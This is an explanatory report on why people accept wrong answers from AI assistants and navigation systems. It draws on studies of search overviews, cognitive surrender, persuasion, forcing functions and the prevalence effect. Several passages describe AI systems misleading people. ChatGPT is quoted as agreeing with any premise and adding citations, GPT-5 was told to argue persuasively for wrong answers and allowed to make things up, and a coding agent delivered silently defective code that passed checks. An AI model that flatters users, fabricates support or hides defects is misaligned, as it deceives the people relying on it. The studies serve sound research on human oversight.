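The three audits differ too much for the table to show a trend. Half of the trending searches were about sport, and Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on any page the overview cited. Oumi looked only at the fragments of text that Google's links pointed to, so it may have counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence was further down the page. The health questions were long and often complicated, and answers to the more complicated ones were less well supported.

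Agnoli and colleagues also found that 20.8 per cent of all statements were factual claims without a citation, which a reader couldn't check this way at all. Among overviews for questions the researchers classed as low risk, 6.4 per cent had no citations. The figure rose to 17.6 per cent for questions they classed as high risk, where L is likely to be largest.

### Pages that are wrong themselves

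An answer can summarise a page faithfully and still mislead if the page is wrong. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, tested this by publishing a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place, in which he placed first among technology journalists. A day later Google's overview listed him first and cited his victory. Anyone who checked the overview against his post would have found that the two matched.

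A page may also contain both the right and the wrong answer. Google's overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages the overview cited, one didn't mention the date, one was imprecise, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. A reader who searched the Wikipedia page for "1987" would have found apparent support. To discover the conflict, she would have had to read on or find another source, such as the Jamaican newspaper that reported the opening the next day.

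No audit gives a reliable rate for this fault, since measuring it requires knowing the truth as well as what the page contains. Agnoli and colleagues came closest. They had a language model grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question, and found no relationship between an overview's score and how well the cited pages supported it. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. The researchers suggest three possible explanations but couldn't tell which was right: the pages may be out of date, Google's model may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or it may write an answer first and look for matching pages afterwards.

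This result means that a high share of supported statements doesn't guarantee a good answer, though looking for support can still be useful. Overviews lost most of their accuracy points for leaving things out, and a cited page can support every sentence of an answer that omits something important.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, developed the SIFT method for dealing with pages that are wrong. Its steps are to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. To investigate a source, a reader leaves the page and looks at what others have written about it, because the owners of a dishonest site can describe it however they like. A search for reports by anyone other than Germain would have been enough to check the claim about the hot-dog championship.

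Searching for other coverage can mislead readers if the search returns poor pages. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online to judge news articles made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

### How often people open the links

People rarely open the pages an AI summary cites. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On Google results pages with an AI summary, these adults clicked a link in the summary on 1 per cent of visits and an ordinary search result on 8 per cent. They clicked an ordinary result on 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary.

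Google doesn't show summaries at random, so some of that difference may come from the kinds of question that produce them. Xu and colleagues cite a later field experiment that avoided this problem by assigning people at random. In that experiment, the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent and increased searches that ended without any click by 33 per cent, and users did not report being more satisfied.

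It is often sensible not to click through to a source, because a wrong answer to many searches would do too little harm to justify the effort of checking. The browsing data don't show whether the same people click when an error could hurt them. In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants checked every answer and others checked none, which suggests that habit has a large influence.

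Spatharioti and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which participants researched consumer products using either a chatbot or ordinary search. Yazan and colleagues report that the chatbot group made fewer queries and were more satisfied, but tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. When the chatbot's information was right, the two groups made about equally accurate decisions.

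In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured parts of the chatbot's answers to show how confident the model was in them. People who saw the colours noticed wrong information much more often and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures hardly changed. Such colours help only if the model is less confident where it is wrong. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, the model's confidence did not reliably indicate its errors.

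### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

A tool can make checking quicker by finding the relevant passage or by indicating whether the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared these approaches. They gave each of 162 people 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced an average of 30 per cent of the answers with plausible wrong ones and asked participants to mark each answer correct or incorrect.

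One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer. The last group saw an explanation by a language model. The researchers told these participants only that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. They had in fact told the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
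|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. Out of 100 answers, 30 are wrong. The number of correct judgements minus the number of acceptances equals the wrong answers rejected minus the wrong answers accepted. For the full article, this difference is 85.7 − 71.5 = 14.2. Since the rejected and accepted wrong answers add up to 30, people rejected about 22 and accepted about 8.

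The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People who read the model's explanations accepted nearly every right answer and also more than half of the wrong ones. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did.

Checking an answer took 7.6 seconds longer with the passages than with the explanations, but the share of wrong answers people caught rose from about 0.41 to 0.81. If one answer in twenty is wrong and people detect errors at these rates, the extra time is worthwhile when an unnoticed error does more harm than losing 7.6 / (0.05 × 0.40) = 380 seconds, or about six minutes. Passages also led people to reject more right answers. If each of those rejections adds a minute of checking, the threshold rises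 to about 13 minutes. Explanations may therefore suit trivial questions, but an error in a medical dose or a legal deadline does far more harm than losing a quarter of an hour.

One lesson for designers is that software should find the evidence and leave the judgement to the user. Irons and colleagues link their result to older research on automation, which found that software that gathered information mostly helped people, while software that recommended a decision made them worse at noticing its errors. The lesson applies most clearly to explanations that argue for an answer. The coloured text in the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues also conveyed a judgement, but it directed people to possible errors.

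Passages may be less useful when an answer draws on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. For these answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanations. They also scored somewhat higher than those with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A link that opens the page at the relevant paragraph lets readers find the evidence as quickly as a passage does and also read the text around it. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and professionals might examine an explanation more critically.

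*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about food and health and shows people the evidence before the answer. It draws on a database of facts that software extracted from scientific papers. In a preliminary study with an ordinary chat window and tables of evidence, some of the five participants focused on the answer and trusted the tables too readily. In one example, a user asks why spinach is good for gout, and the table of recognised terms lists gout but not spinach. The software had never looked up spinach, and a user could discover this only by noticing the missing row.

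VArify therefore shows a summary of the evidence first and lets researchers correct the retrieved facts before it generates a new answer. Six people with experience in food science used it to trace some errors to their origin, and some recognised from their own knowledge that the database was incomplete. But when a fact was missing from both the retrieved evidence and the person's knowledge, they had no way to notice the gap. The piano driver would likewise miss last month's resurfacing if she had never heard of it and no page the tool retrieved mentioned it.

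### Pressing the assistant for more evidence

A user who doubts an answer can ask the assistant to look further. Caulfield recommends *sorting prompts*, which ask for evidence on both sides of a claim. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes one of Caulfield's examples, in which Google's AI Mode usually recognised misinformation about a photograph but sometimes accepted it. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against the photo being genuine, the reply began neutrally and then concluded that the photo was fake.

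Other prompts ask the assistant to separate facts from misconceptions and hype, or to find the latest information, explain what it changes, and link to it. The piano driver could ask, "What is the evidence for and against a van 3.2 metres high fitting under the Mill Lane bridge?" This works better than "Are you sure?", because the assistant may respond to that by defending its answer or giving way without looking anything up. Asking only for evidence that the van will fit would be worse, because assistants can find support for almost any position. Ben Stolovitz, whom Willison also quotes, complains that ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and adds citations.

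The case for sorting prompts rests mostly on examples. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues offers some indirect support, since people who consulted another AI source tended to answer more accurately, while those who used ordinary web search did not. But participants chose their own sources, so those who asked a second AI may have been better at using chatbots. Two assistants may also rely on the same mistaken page, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. When a sorting prompt produces new links, the user still has to open the relevant one and read the passage.

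## Why people accept answers they could have caught

People don't miss errors only because checking is a nuisance, since some miss errors that are in plain view. Some drivers follow a navigation system towards a bridge that is too low for their vehicle, even though a sign in front of them gives the height. In experiments, people have given up their own right answers for a chatbot's wrong ones.

### Drivers who kept going

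Accidents in which a driver follows a navigation system into danger are nicknamed "Death by GPS", although most reported ones killed nobody. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic study of them in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. The police forces and road safety agencies they contacted had no database of such accidents, so they searched a newspaper archive for reports in English from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event left 158 incidents, which two researchers trained in geography and computer science sorted by type, seriousness and cause.

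| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 90 | 57% |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespass | 5 | 3% |

Fifty-two people died in these incidents. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57 per cent of the crashes, compared with 15 per cent in a sample of crashes reported to police in the US. Drivers also hit buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges far more often than in ordinary crashes.

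The researchers identified a technical cause in 120 incidents. In 64 of these, road details were missing from the map or wrong, most often the road's physical condition, such as width or surface (30 incidents), or the clearance under a bridge (17). Only 15 involved the wrong destination, as in the drives to Carpi and Rom.

When a navigation system lacks a bridge's clearance height, the screen doesn't show that anything is missing, but the driver can often read the height on the bridge itself. She can also see when tarmac gives way to dirt. Lin and colleagues didn't count how often drivers could see such evidence, and newspaper reports would seldom show this, so the study offers only individual cases. One woman drove into a swamp and explained, "This was the road it told me to take". Another driver followed her device's instructions onto the wrong slip road and drove 48 kilometres on the wrong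 side of a highway.

In a third case, a man driving at night reached a slip road beside a railway line. His device told him to turn right, and he turned onto the tracks. He had driven ten kilometres along them when a train destroyed his car, though he jumped out in time. The display probably made things worse. Navigation software corrects small errors in the satellite signal by moving the car's displayed position to the nearest road on the map, so his screen would have shown him on the slip road while he was on the railway.

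People can also easily explain away evidence that an answer is wrong. A British family was stranded for four days in Australia on an unsealed road that heavy rain had turned to mud. They had followed their navigation device because they thought its route was a big shortcut. An unpaved road can be a sign that the software has made a mistake, but a driver who thinks it has found a quicker way would expect such a road. Noel Santillan reasoned similarly in Iceland when he thought of a reason why a hotel might be hours from where it should have been.

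Among incidents where the reports showed whether the driver was local, 78 per cent involved people away from home. These drivers have the most reason to rely on the device and the least local knowledge to check it against. They also use navigation systems more than locals do, so the figure doesn't measure how much riskier an unfamiliar road is.

Some drivers weren't looking at the road. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a nonessential feature, such as zoom. Giving these drivers fewer reasons to look at the screen would help, but a driver who sees the mud and carries on needs a reason to doubt the route.

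Newspapers tend to cover fatal accidents more than other incidents, and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many drivers turned back in time. So the study shows that people sometimes follow a device despite clear evidence that it is wrong, but not how often.

### Right and wrong advice on the same puzzles

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose work on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits, distinguished two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In an *error of commission*, a person follows the machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Suppose a driver is following a navigation system in a van 3.2 metres high. She commits the first error if she never looks for a height sign at a low bridge because the system gave no warning. She commits the second if she reads "3.0 m" on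 the sign and drives on because the route goes that way.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, set up errors of commission in the laboratory and online by giving people seven puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In an invented example of such a puzzle, a piano and its stool cost £1,100 together, and the piano costs £1,000 more than the stool. Many people think the stool costs £100, but it costs £50. If the stool cost £100, the piano would cost £1,100 and the two together £1,200. Anyone who does that sum can catch the error without looking anything up.

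Each puzzle came with a chat window connected to GPT-4o, which people were free to ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. In the first of three experiments, 238 people had the chat window and 121 worked alone.

People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent. The table shows how many puzzles people solved in this experiment and the third, which added rewards and feedback for one group.

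| Puzzles solved | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The figure of 79.8 per cent exaggerates the harm, because the wrong advice was the answer many people would have given anyway. Those who worked alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, or 14.3 points, is a better measure of the advice's effect, but it includes people who never opened the chat. If the chat window made no difference to them, the drop among those who opened it was about 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points.

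People with the chat window were also more confident, averaging 77 per cent compared with 65 per cent for those working alone. Their confidence didn't fall measurably when they received more of the wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*: adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with deliberately handing over a limited task, as people do with a calculator. Their results fit the idea but don't prove it, because the experiments mainly recorded what people answered and how sure they were. Someone who got the price of the stool wrong after reading the explanation carefully and finding it convincing would produce the same data as someone who copied the answer without reading. Telling people to pay attention would help only the person who hadn't read the explanation.

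In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They opened the chatbot slightly less often than people with unlimited time, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. They followed wrong advice about as often (72 per cent, compared with 75 per cent). The time limit lowered their accuracy with or without help. On puzzles without the chat window, they solved 33 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for people without a limit. Under the same limit, regular users of the chatbot solved 71 per cent when its advice was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong.

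In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each puzzle they solved, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. But they still solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong, almost 19 percentage points less than without the AI. The drop was about 12 points in the other group, which solved fewer puzzles without the AI.

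Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to mislead. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking tended to do better when the advice was wrong, but none of these differences eliminated the effect.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to use it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people do this when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

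The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about online, and chose a model that got them wrong almost every time, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6 per cent. The model sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers it had given earlier. This time, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the questions, and people with AI declined 3 per cent.

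These two experiments had no penalty for a wrong answer, and "I don't know" never counted as right, so copying the chatbot made sense even for someone who doubted it. The remaining three experiments are more informative because some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. For them, answering made money on average only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong.

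In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as a summary appears above search results. The table shows the results, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
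| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

When money was at stake, people without AI lost an average of 0.7 cents per question, or about 4 cents over all six. People who saw the AI's answers lost 6.5 cents per question, or 39 cents in all, so they would have done better to decline every time.

The data didn't support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that the stakes would have less effect on people with AI. They had expected fluent answers to override the incentive to decline. In the fourth experiment, for example, the stakes raised the share of declined questions from 32 to 41 per cent without AI and from 2 to 8 per cent with it, and those increases were not significantly different. When people could choose whether to ask the model, the stakes also made them ask less often, for instance on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3.

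The wrong advice filled gaps in people's knowledge, but it also replaced answers they would have got right. With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right, while those with it got 9.2 per cent, a difference of about 18 questions in every 100. In one experiment, people's average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

### What deliberately wrong advice can show

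Neither research team measured how much harm AI advice does in everyday life. Shaw and Nave made their model give wrong answers about half the time on puzzles it could have solved. Marcoccia and colleagues chose both the questions and the model so that the advice would fail. They also put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly. All three failed only on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

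The researchers had good reason to choose questions that the model would get wrong. If its advice were usually right, following it would raise people's scores, and nobody could tell sensible trust from carelessness. But participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions. Someone whose chatbot answers most film questions correctly has some reason to feel 76 per cent sure of its answer about a uniform. The confidence ratings therefore show that people were badly wrong about these answers, but not that their general opinion of chatbots was unreasonable.

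The two sets of questions also test different abilities. Someone who has never seen the cartoon has no way to work out the turtle's colour and can only admit to not knowing. Shaw and Nave's puzzles, such as the price of the stool, can be solved by reasoning, so they are closer to the situation of the driver who has the bridge sign in front of her.

People might follow a confident stranger as readily as a chatbot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared the two. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, who was either GPT-5 or another participant, and could change their answers. The researchers told each adviser which answer to argue for.

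On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. When arguing for a wrong answer, GPT-5 persuaded the participant 63 per cent of the time, and human advisers did so 33 per cent of the time. Some human advisers thought the answer they were defending was wrong, and those who believed it succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Much of the willingness to accept bad advice is therefore not specific to AI, but the AI was still more persuasive.

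Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants whether the adviser was a person, though 94 per cent of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed it was an AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', which may have given it an advantage regardless of what people thought of machines. The human advisers were members of the public, so the result doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor or a local driver.

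### When following the tool is sensible

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system is not inherently irrational, and may be the best policy when the system is better than the person. Their figures support this. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant solved an average of 51 per cent of the puzzles ((71.0 + 31.5) / 2), compared with 46 per cent for people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong about half of the time.

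If people kept the same habits with an assistant that was right a fraction *a* of the time, access to it would leave their average score unchanged when

71.0a + 31.5(1 − a) = 45.8

which gives a = 0.36. Any assistant that was right more often than that would help them on average. With one that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would solve 69 per cent of the puzzles. Someone who copied every answer would solve 95 per cent. At that level of accuracy, people would lose far more by ignoring the assistant than by trusting it.

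This is a strong argument for deferring on puzzles, where every mistake is equally serious, but on the road some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a navigation system saves a van driver five minutes on each of 999 trips, then sends her into a low bridge on the next, causing £2,000 of damage. At £20 an hour, the 83 hours she saved are worth about £1,665, so she is worse off even though the system was right 99.9 per cent of the time. She could have kept nearly all of the benefit by following the route and reading the signs at bridges. The case for deference is strongest when checking is difficult or impossible, and weak when a glance is enough.

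Sensible deference also depends on knowing how often the tool is right about the kind of question being asked. Jones and colleagues found that people learn little about this from using a tool unless someone tells them the correct answers. In one experiment, people received no feedback during four conversations with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In a fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90 per cent of those it had always advised correctly and 89 per cent of those it had always advised wrongly.

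When people did see the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 95 and 61 per cent, so even an adviser that had made four mistakes persuaded most people. The researchers had picked a final question on which participants were unsure of their own answer, which made persuasion easier.

Most people also trusted the AI enough to follow it from the first conversation. The researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved reliable. People mainly stopped following it if they saw evidence that it was wrong, so a user who never sees such evidence has little reason to stop.

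### Making people think before they accept

Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions*, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) adapted three of them to AI advice. The first hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked a button. The second had people decide before they saw the suggestion, then let them change their minds. The third made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, which gave them time to form their own idea and then compare it with the AI's explanation.

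According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), these forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people found the effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can make users perform worse. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the designs that help most.

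Later experiments suggest that hiding the advice behind a button does little by itself. Marcoccia and colleagues used a button in their fourth experiment and displayed the advice automatically in their fifth. With money at stake, people declined 8 per cent of the questions and got 16 per cent right when they had to press the button, compared with 7 and 14 per cent when the advice appeared automatically. Shaw and Nave's participants also had to open the chat themselves, and those who did usually followed its advice.

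There is a better rationale for deciding before seeing the machine's answer, which is that the first answer a person sees tends to pull her judgement towards it. Deciding first also gives her something to compare with the advice. A driver who has estimated an hour's journey will notice an arrival time eight hours away. But a first answer doesn't protect her from a persuasive conversation. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some people were persuaded even though everyone had answered each question before discussing it.

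In one of those experiments, with 420 people, the last question was one they had each answered correctly, with about 95 per cent confidence. When feedback had shown the AI to be right in four earlier conversations, and it then argued for the wrong answer, it persuaded 67 per cent of people to give up their correct one. Others with the same history saw only a one-line message naming the wrong option, and 25 per cent of them changed their minds. The experiment had no group that saw the advice before answering, so it can't show how much worse people would have done without answering first. The researchers had also told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, which ordinary assistants are not meant to do.

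A user who wants to compare an AI's answer with her own may be safer reading a short statement of that answer than discussing it with the AI. Navigation systems already work this way, since they display a route without any argument for it.

Delays take up users' time and can lead them to reject right answers. In an invented example, a tool is wrong once in every 20 answers, and a 30-second delay helps the user catch one in ten of the errors she would otherwise have missed. If she would have missed every error without the delay, she must sit through 200 delays, or 100 minutes in all, to catch one more. If the extra thought also makes her reject one right answer in a hundred, she will lose about two right answers over the same period. A delay might be worthwhile before a drug dose calculation, but it would be absurd before every restaurant search.

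In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with plenty of time accepted wrong advice as often as people under a time limit, which suggests that time alone doesn't protect people. A pause probably helps only if the person uses it to work on the problem. A message such as "What would you expect the answer to be?" gives her a task, unlike a spinning wheel, which leaves her free to look at her phone.

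Rewards for accuracy help somewhat. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. In Marcoccia and colleagues' own experiments, the small payments made people with AI more accurate, but still much less accurate than people working without it. They acknowledge that larger sums, or a threat to reputation, might have a greater effect.

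Shaw and Nave combined rewards with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two made people reject more bad advice. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback accounted for much of the effect, because their participants became more selective after seeing the correct answers, without any bonus for being right. Combining rewards and feedback also didn't make people suspicious of all advice, as forcing functions can. People who received both followed 92 per cent of the correct advice they were given, compared with 88 per cent in the other group.

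Participants learned from feedback how reliable the AI had been so far, but those who had seen it succeed four times were the easiest to mislead on the fifth question. A good record justifies more trust in general, but it doesn't show which answer will be wrong.

General warnings are the easiest remedy to provide and probably the weakest. Jones and colleagues told their participants that the adviser might not always be correct and asked them to think critically, but most still changed their answers in the first two experiments. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped a little. Many navigation systems also remind drivers at startup to watch the road, but Lin and colleagues note that research on software has found such blanket warnings ineffective.

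One recommendation is to tie warnings to a particular danger. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest" route through rural Nevada, unaware that it included a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. A note beside the word "shortest" about the road's condition would have given them a reason to choose differently before they set off.

For the driver on the railway line, Lin and colleagues suggest using information the device already has. If the satellite position keeps differing slightly from the road on the map, and another line runs close beside that road, the device could prompt the driver to look around and confirm that the car is on a road. They haven't tested this, and prompting too often would annoy people. But the driver would be prompted to check the surroundings, the one thing that could reveal the error, when there was a specific reason to doubt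 the screen.

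## Staying alert and skilled after many correct answers

In many of the experiments on accepting wrong advice, the AI was wrong half the time, and in some it was wrong every time. Everyday tools are right far more often, so a user may go weeks without getting a wrong answer. By the time one appears, she may have stopped looking closely, and if she no longer does the work herself, she may also have become worse at recognising a mistake.

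### An operator with little to do

Engineers ran into this problem in factories and cockpits long before AI assistants existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

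Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but she notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

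Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct the error. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. Experts also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in suddenly has to act without that knowledge.

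Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. She also reported a worry that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Unlike the plant operator, a driver with a navigation system doesn't have to watch constantly, because the route stays on the screen until she looks at it. But like the operator, she rarely meets an error, and following routes gives her no practice in planning them.

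### Looking elsewhere

Psychologists call it *complacency* when people check an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft by hand and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low.

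Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that both experts and novices show it, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it. They attribute complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

Paying less attention to something that nearly always works is often sensible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several had deliberately chosen to check less. One checked a system's work at first, then decided to "let it do it" once it was doing well. Others checked only important work. But some realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One described being "snapped" out of it when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

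### The rarer the target, the more people miss

People can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they examine every case and can take as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect*.

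Trained professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital over nine months. About 1 per cent of the X-rays read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30 per cent). Nine months later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 X-rays in one session and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

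Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the result, because people should try harder for real patients than for a test. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20 per cent, compared with 27 in the experiment), although that difference could be due to chance.

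The effect may be much stronger for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see.

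Researchers have proposed several causes of the prevalence effect. A person who expects to find nothing stops looking sooner and is less willing to call a doubtful item a target, and her mind may also wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, and asked after about every fourth search whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering could account for most of the prevalence effect. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because people whose minds wandered took longer to decide that there was no T, while people searching for rare targets decided faster.

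The people in these experiments were looking for something visible, a cancer or a T, rather than reading an assistant's answers, where an error may leave nothing to see. Readers probably also miss more errors when errors are rare, but we can't tell from these experiments how many more.

### A weaker check and a better result

A falling catch rate doesn't necessarily leave the user worse off. In this invented example, a user asks an older tool and a newer one 1,000 questions each, and never rejects a right answer.

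| Invented counts | Older tool, 90% right | Newer tool, 99% right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 100 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| Errors the user corrects | 50 | 2 |
| Errors left | 50 | 8 |

Her check has become much weaker, but she ends up with 8 wrong answers instead of 50. The number left is

errors left = questions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With the older tool, the user misses 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 errors, or 5 per cent of the questions. Any tool that is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time would leave fewer errors, even if she never checked it. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a better tool has made people worse off, because the number of missed errors also depends on how often the tool is wrong.

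But the count treats all errors as equal, and developers may find it easier to remove common mistakes than rare ones. Suppose that two of the older tool's 100 errors are serious, such as a route under a low bridge, and cost £2,000 each, while the other 98 cost £5 each. If the user corrects half of each kind, the rest cost her 49 × £5 + 1 × £2,000 = £2,245. Suppose the newer tool makes only eight of the £5 errors but still makes both serious ones. If she catches 20 per cent of each kind, an average of 6.4 £5 errors and 1.6 serious ones remain, which cost her £32 + £3,200 = £3,232. She loses about 44 per cent more money than with the older tool, even though she is left with far fewer wrong answers.

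She would do better if she looked harder for the errors that matter most, and there is some evidence that people can do this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which rewards for finding rare targets reduced the prevalence effect. But she has to know which errors would be serious, and a driver who has never thought about bridge heights won't check them.

### Seventy-one hidden defects

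Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment that shows where checks fail. They gave 36 people who knew basic Python six short programming tasks each, along with a coding agent, an AI system that wrote its changes directly into the file. Participants inspected the work, tested it or asked for corrections, then decided whether to hand it over.

Before the handover, the program had to pass a set of automatic checks. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the program met every requirement. In each round of three tasks, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with an obvious defect that failed them. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

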